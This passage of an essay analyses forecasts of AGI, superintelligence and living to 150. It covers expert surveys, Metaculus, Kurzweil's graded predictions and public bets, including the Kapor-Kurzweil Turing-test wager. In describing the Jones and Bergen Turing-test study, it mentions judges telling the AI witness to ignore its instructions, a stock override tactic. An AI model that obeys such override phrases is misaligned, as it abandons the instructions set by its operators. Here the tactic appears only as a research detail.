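The overall estimate was a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, but the groups differed widely. Participants at the AGI conferences, who want the field to return to building general AI, put the chance at 90%, while the most-cited researchers put it at 50%. The AGI conference participants also had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of all the answers, which raised the overall figure. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence within those 30 years, but the most-cited researchers thought it only as likely as not.

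On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 24% chance of being extremely good for humanity in the long run, a 28% chance of being good on balance, a 17% chance of being neutral, a 13% chance of being bad and an 18% chance of being extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. Attendees of the AGI conferences, the group keenest to build such machines, put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers.

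Respondents entered the years by which they thought the machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked a box marked "never". Ticking "never" at 90% means that the respondent's probability never reaches 90%, not that they thought the machine impossible. Twenty-eight people ticked it at 90%, seven at 50% and two at 10%. About one in six therefore had some doubt that the machine would ever arrive, but very few thought it unlikely.

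Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the 2040 date, but it does affect 2075, their median date for a 90% chance. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any year would move that median past 2075.

An earlier poll produced far more "nevers". In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 50 said never and 50 said more than 50 years. But the number of "nevers" depended on the question. On the same day, only 15 of 110 said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Perhaps many of the sceptics accepted that a machine could think but doubted that it could simulate "every other aspect", which might include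 feelings or consciousness.

Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who found the idea confused wouldn't reply. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote talk at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 other non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer. Only three did. Two of them gave fairly early dates, but so few replies provide almost no evidence about what non-respondents think.

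### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, inviting everyone it can reach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2,778 surveyed in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in 2026, reports answers from December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, gives the dates from that latest survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

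Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

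Researchers' forecasts for tasks (around 2042) and for occupations (around 2098) shouldn't differ. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. If one person says AI will match people around 2042 and another says around 2098, they may be quoting the same survey and agree about the pace of research.

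In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That can't be a correct reading of the question, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption for both events.

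Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they mention two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The forecasts for occupations could therefore include the chance of a war or a collapse, which would make automation by any given date less likely and push back the date for even odds. The people asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate probably leads people to give later dates.

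The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations has shrunk in years since 2022, but not in proportion. In each of the last three surveys, researchers expected all occupations to take about four times as long as all tasks. As a further check, Grace and colleagues asked each researcher how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it, and projected that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years researchers forecast for all tasks in 2023 and far below the 93 they forecast for all occupations.

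The dates can also move for no obvious reason. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI doing all tasks came 13 years closer, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came only one year closer on average. Dates for tasks expected soon have less room to move, but a forecast that shifts by 13 years in one year, after shifting by only one year in the previous six, can't have been very firm.

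### How a doubt becomes a late date

Grace and colleagues combine answers in a way that hides doubts about whether the event will ever happen. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Because a gamma distribution always climbs to 100% in the end, the method assumes that everyone thinks the event will happen eventually.

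A sceptic who would never put the chance of human-level AI above 40%, however distant the date, might answer 8% within 10 years, 16% within 20 and 35% within 50. A gamma curve can match all three answers almost exactly, but it keeps rising and passes 50% after about 80 years. The survey would then wrongly record her as expecting even odds in 80 years.

In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave the years at which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put the 50% date for AI that can do all tasks 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. This may be partly because respondents who must name a year for 90% are under some pressure to accept that the event will come, while those asked for a probability 50 years from now can stop at 35%. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

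The questions about superintelligence avoid this problem because, like Müller and Bostrom's, they assume that human-level machines already exist. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of that point, and 60% within 30 years. The 60% figure is much closer to the 50% from the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey than to the 90% from the AGI conferences. Researchers also gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

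Portfolio reports that the median chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can double when a few of them move from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024. In a different survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but a person can give something a 10% chance and still worry more about other things day to day.

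### A panel that asks both questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports spring 2026 forecasts of whether and when more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median probability of such agreement before 2100 was 80%. Assuming the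 panel does agree, the median forecast for the year was 2050, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065.

These are p and G, the two numbers that most forecasts leave mixed together, so the overall forecast follows by multiplying.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
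| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, so their date of 2050 is not the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not.

Even the 40% is an approximation, because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Here are three imaginary panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives | By 2050, overall |
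|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Emil | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Farah | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 19% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's actual forecast is 19%. If Dana and Farah swap their answers about timing, the medians for plausibility and timing stay the same, but the median forecast rises to about 48%. The error depends on whether people who doubt AGI also expect it late, and nobody can tell that from the medians alone. The error could be substantial, because about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement among experts. The institute could find the actual median forecast by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

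The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier year of 2047. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance that Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to exist at about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Those figures imply a 27% chance of a declaration by 2050 if one comes by 2100, compared with a little over 50% in the 2026 forecasts. The questions and some of the forecasters differ, but the comparison suggests that superforecasters find AGI about as plausible as before and expect it much sooner.

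Both questions depend on what somebody will say about AGI, which gives forecasters a clear event to predict but can cause confusion. An early panel question asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that a quarter of them will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, but this isn't a 25% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally blurred this difference, and the institute corrected the text after readers complained. The AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

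AGI under this definition also isn't superintelligence. Multiplying the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 with AI Impacts' 60% chance of far superior machines within the following 30 years gives a rough estimate of at least 24% for superintelligence by 2080. This mixes two sets of experts and two definitions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Caviola and Saad split the question even further, though for a different event. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about computers capable of subjective experience. The median answers were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 73% that someone will ever create them, and 50% that they will exist by 2050. The drop from 90% to 73% covers things that are possible but never happen, such as the domed cities Pinker remembered from his childhood. Few forecasts of superintelligence make room for that gap.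 (Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important, so the numbers matter less than the design.)

### Why the dates still differ

On 26 July 2026, the median community forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each from nearly 2,000 forecasters. Software alone could meet the weaker definition, while the stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Metaculus also shows the full spread of each forecast, including the probability beyond the last date on the scale. That probability includes both the chance that the event happens after that date and the chance that it never happens.

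The 2032 date is about 18 years before the expert panel's conditional date. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because passing a fixed list of tests is easier than beating top professionals at nearly all desk work. Sarma and colleagues agree that definitions cause some of the disagreement between forecasts, but note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They attribute the rest to disputes about whether current methods will suffice, how quickly capabilities will grow and how quickly society will adopt them.

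The expert panel seems to expect a slowdown in the recent growth of the length of software tasks AI can complete. Its median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the general public said 2037. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If that doubled every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, it would reach eight hours in about ten months, or early 2027. The AI Futures Project builds its model on that trend, so it gets earlier dates than the panel.

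Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, because they treat these as independent methods. (Language models wrote most of their review's first draft, with researchers directing and checking it.) That independence is limited, because Metaculus forecasters read the surveys, survey respondents read news about the models, and everyone saw ChatGPT. When the same surprise moves all the methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had moved for separate reasons.

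### Who answers, and what the question assumes

Survey results can depend most on who is asked. When 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk answered a survey in February 2026, their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible. The poll used a fairly mild definition of AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Even so, about half of the researchers thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought so for superintelligence.

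Fisher and Severini suspect that survey results reflect the advocates' assumptions, because people who already believe in AGI are more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered similar complaints about the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The worry is reasonable, since only 15% of the researchers invited took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, responds in the organisation's *FAQ* to the objection that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median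 risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners aren't producing the risk figure, although it doesn't test whether they influenced the forecast dates.

Some of the bias may instead push the forecast dates later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, and they were less likely than average to respond. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. If these staff share their employers' views, including more of them would make the forecast dates earlier.

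However, a higher response rate wouldn't address Dreyfus's complaint, because he objected to the question itself. Asking when superhuman machines will exist can lead people to assume that they will, even people who have never read Kurzweil. Someone who has hardly thought about the subject will probably come up with a date if required to give one. Asking first whether such machines will ever exist would be an easy way to find out how much the wording affects the answers.

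People who build AI are also not necessarily good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe researchers' forecasts as one piece of evidence rather than a reliable guide. Superforecasters are skilled at prediction but generally lack expertise in AI, and their agreement with the experts on 80% is mildly reassuring. But they earned their reputation on questions about politics and world events that resolved within a few years.

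### Life extension

There is little survey evidence on life extension. The surveys above give dates for machine intelligence but none for longevity escape velocity. The best-known probabilities for the latter come from de Grey, a single advocate. Gladyshev surveyed researchers, but about the nature of ageing. The 68% chance of someone reaching 127 this century is a projection from existing death rates, so it leaves out the treatments advocates rely on.

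A useful survey would copy the two-part question about AGI. It could ask researchers how likely it is that, before 2100, official remaining life expectancy at age 65 in some country will rise by at least one year annually for ten consecutive years, and in which decade this would most likely happen if it does. They should answer once assuming superintelligence arrives by 2080 and once assuming it doesn't, since Kurzweil's forecast depends almost entirely on whether it does.

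The AI surveys provide only part of what is needed to estimate the chance of living to 150. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2080 is roughly 24%, rather than the enthusiast's 80%, and the chance of such a treatment without superintelligence stays at 3%. If a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of finding the treatment in time, the overall probability is about 14%. With the biologist's estimate of 10%, it is about 5%. Biologists are better placed to estimate a superintelligence's chance of finding the treatment, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of it.

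## Bets and the scoring of past predictions

Nobody can grade most forecasts of superintelligence or radical life extension yet, because their dates haven't arrived. But some of the dates people have given for human-level AI since the 1950s have passed. Kurzweil has published long lists of smaller predictions, and a few experts have bet money on the large ones.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

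Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 statements about the future of AI that two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had gathered. Ninety-five included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year by which the chance reached 50% if the forecaster gave odds. A few forecasters gave dates for superintelligence, or for something weaker than human-level AI, and he left those dates unchanged. Other cases needed judgement, such as "within thirty years", which could mean about thirty years or at most thirty.

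Sixty-two of the predictions came from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had improved predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They had expected this, because experts usually get good at a task by finding out quickly whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on human-level AI. They also argued that people are much better at predicting how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Video game companies usually predict their release dates fairly well, but mathematicians seldom say when they will solve a famous open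 problem. Anyone who predicts when AI will arrive purely from the growth of computing power is assuming that it needs only hard work.

The study shows that most of the experts must be wrong, since their dates contradict one another, but it can't show which ones, because most of the dates were still in the future in 2012. People who predict human-level AI in "twenty years" every decade will eventually be right if it ever arrives. That prediction had failed by 1990 for someone who made it in 1970, but made in 2010 it gives a date of 2030, which now looks reasonable.

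Published predictions also overrepresent enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, reports that AGI researchers appear more optimistic than other AI researchers. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed far more people than had published predictions, and most of them seem to have thought that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2014. Armstrong's method counts a survey as one prediction, the median expert's, so sceptics like these have little weight among the 95 predictions.

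### Rescue within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, her colleague at MIT, the two matched for every person. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

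In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, made a similar attempt in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His evidence was thin, since only about half of the singularity predictions he found met this condition, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. A 40-year-old would then have sixty years left, so even a fairly cautious forecast would fit the law.

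Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI at the very end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of the expected death. The same collection doesn't support Kelly's looser version either. Assuming that people live to 80, only 19 of 46 people expected AI within their lifetime in their earliest prediction.

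AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also checks whether predictions vary with the forecaster's age. If people based their predicted dates on when they expected to die, a 70-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. In the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero.

But human-level AI doesn't by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts suggests the law may still hold for events that could save lives, such as uploading. Nobody seems to have published a test for life extension, where wishful thinking should be strongest. The two best-known dates fit the law, since Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032 and de Grey will be 73 in 2036. Two cases prove very little, though, and almost any date in the next thirty years would suit a middle-aged advocate. Forecasts from the young and the very old would be better evidence. If advocates in their twenties expected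 escape velocity around 2070 and advocates in their eighties expected it around 2030, it would be hard to deny that hope was affecting the dates.

### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that he was still quoting to Fortune (2017).

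For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Predictions for | Marked by | Number | True or nearly | False or nearly | The rest |
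|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% partially correct |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% undecided |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% undecided |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% undecided |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86% and the volunteers' 30% comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried computers in their shirt pockets and wore music players as pins. A volunteer who pictured a computer sewn into a jacket would mark it wrong. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and argued that a few military and specialist models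 were enough to make this correct.

Kurzweil was also generous about dates. He counted predictions as "essentially correct" if they were a few years from coming true, because the book made its predictions by decade. His translating telephone wasn't on sale in June 2009 but had become a popular phone app by December, and few people would dispute counting that one. But a three-year allowance is nearly a third of a ten-year forecast.

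The number of predictions depends on how the marker divides the text, which is why Kurzweil found 147 and Armstrong found 172 in the same book. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers marked these as two predictions, so he could be wrong about intelligent roads and still get credit for the prediction about local roads. Splitting can also lower his score, if four predictions all depend on one technology that never arrived. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, a marker who scores the parts separately will give about 70% on average, while one who requires all three to be right will give about 34%.

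None of the graders was ideal. Kurzweil had a reputation to protect, and some volunteers may not have known which products were already on sale. Other futurists who grade their own predictions also do well. *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* reviewed forecasts for 2025 that its author had helped make in the 1990s, and found 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. The total of 88% is almost the same as Kurzweil's.

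The percentage of predictions that came true also means little unless we know how hard they were. The 2019 volunteers gave their best mark to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. They gave their second-best mark to a much more impressive prediction, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. All 34 volunteers agreed completely on only five predictions, all of them false and most of them about virtual reality. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance. He is probably right, but nobody knows what an informed person making predictions in 1999 would have scored.

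### From pocket computers to 2045

Some readers of these audits suspect that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about when. If most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019, he might always be ten years early, or everything might take twice as long as he thinks. Both explanations would fit the 2009 list, because he wrote it about ten years ahead, but they give quite different dates for his later forecasts.

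| Forecast | Made in | Kurzweil's date | If he is ten years early | If it takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| Singularity as he defines it | 2005 | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2025 | 2032 | 2042 | 2039 |

Neither correction is reliable. Nobody has carefully rescored the 2009 list, and both corrections adjust only when the events would happen, leaving the probability that they happen at all at 100%. They also make no distinction between medical advances and gadgets.

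Kurzweil's correct predictions about consumer technology mostly show that computers kept getting smaller, cheaper and better connected. That supports his hardware trend, but his date for human-level AI also depends on progress in software. His chess prediction is more relevant because it concerned a clear event with a clear date and involved matching a person at intellectual work, though only at one narrow task. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

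Kurzweil's record gives the least support to predictions of longevity escape velocity. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. A company can start selling a new phone within a year or two of designing it, whereas a treatment for ageing has to go through trials in people. No one has scored a prediction that closely resembles the 2045 singularity, so even a score of 86% would be little guide to whether it will happen.

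### Forecasts that were too cautious

Experts have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in AI gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters did worse than the specialists despite their excellent records in earlier contests.

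An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise doesn't prove much. But AI researchers also brought their date for machines that can do all tasks forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which suggests the surprise was widespread. Anyone who discounts Kurzweil because enthusiasts have often been too early should also discount late dates from people who failed to foresee recent progress. But olympiad problems have definite answers that examiners can mark, so the olympiad result is weaker evidence about work without such answers.

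### Kapor against Kurzweil

A bet prevents much of the argument over how to score a prediction, because the two sides have to agree in advance on what counts, by when, and who will judge. It gives only a rough idea of their probabilities, because at even stakes a bettor who cares about the money needs only to think winning is slightly more likely than losing. Kelly helped to set up the Long Bets Foundation with Stewart Brand to host such bets. As Wired explained, any sceptic can challenge a grandiose claim, and the foundation keeps the terms public for as long as the bet lasts.

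The first bet on Long Bets, made in 2002, was between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He argued that people learn what it is to be human by living in a body with other people, and that a machine without that experience would reveal that it wasn't human. *Bet 1* (2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

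*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) specifies that three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each interview. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. These rules still bind Kurzweil, although he now considers the Turing test inadequate.

The bet is still open. In 2014 the organisers of a much easier contest said that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil found the program lacking, although it would have suited him to agree, and posted his own conversation with it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

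The best-known claim since then has much better evidence behind it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each five-minute game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and then chose which was human. Across 1,023 games, the judges picked the systems over the real people at these rates:

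| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, didn't know very much and usually answered in fewer than five words. Most judges made small talk, and only about one game in eight included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges did better when they said something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

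GPT-4.5 passed a fair version of Turing's test, but this doesn't win Kurzweil the bet. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, while each interview in the bet lasts two hours. The persona of a 19-year-old who gives five-word answers would be hard to keep up for that long. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They say it is premature to claim that such models have passed, though they seem to have tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a later experiment in Finland, judges identified the model correctly in 17 games and wrongly in 16, and couldn't decide in 3, which is almost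 exactly what guessing would produce. But with only 33 decided games, judges who could pick correctly 60% of the time would still do this badly about 20% of the time.

Forecasters favoured Kurzweil in 2025. In July, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance, and in September Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave 85%. Manifold's question depends on an official announcement that Kurzweil has won, so the gap may partly reflect doubt about whether anyone will organise the full test in time.

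If Kapor wins, a machine could still pass the same test in 2031. His win should lower people's belief that machines can ever pass more if they had strongly expected one to pass by 2029. If Kurzweil wins, he will have shown that a machine can imitate a person for two hours, but not that it can do everyone's intellectual work, let alone that it is superintelligent.

### Austad against Olshansky

The bet on human lifespan began in 2000, when a magazine quoted the biologist Steven Austad as saying that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. According to The Herald, Olshansky assumed the magazine had misquoted Austad and called to check, but Austad stood by the claim. On 15 September each man put $150 into an investment fund, and they signed a contract that pays the winner or his descendants in 2150.

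Austad and his opponent doubled the stakes in 2016. Cohen reports that this followed a study in *Nature* implying that human lifespan had already reached its limit. Austad told The Herald that he was "more convinced than ever" that he would win, because of drugs that slow ageing. Newswise's *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best* put the eventual prize at half a billion dollars. If nobody added any money, the original $300 would have to grow by about 10% a year for 150 years to reach that sum.

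Accounts of Austad's signed bet give different terms. Newswise describes a bet that someone will live to 150 by 2150, while Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* quotes a report that the person must have been born before 2001. McCann, in *Wanna Bet?*, adds that the person's cognition must be intact. This last condition matters because Austad would win nothing if a treatment preserved the body but not the brain.

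Olshansky said that 130 was about the limit, but he wins the bet even if someone lives to 149. On current death rates, he is almost certain to win. At the death rate that Barbi and colleagues found among very old Italians, a 110-year-old has about a one in a trillion chance of reaching 150. So Austad is betting that treatments will arrive in time for people who were already alive in 2000. The youngest of them will turn 60 in 2060, which gives researchers several decades.

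The two men disagree less about biology than their bet suggests. In *Could humans live to 150?*, Olshansky says he is "very optimistic" that people will be able to slow ageing, and expects this "in our lifetime". A drug could slow ageing and add ten or twenty healthy years to most lives without getting anyone to 150.

Olshansky could win well before 2150. If the last person born before 2001 dies at 125, the result will be clear by about 2125. But his win wouldn't show that living to 150 is impossible, because a child born in 2001 could still reach that age in 2151.
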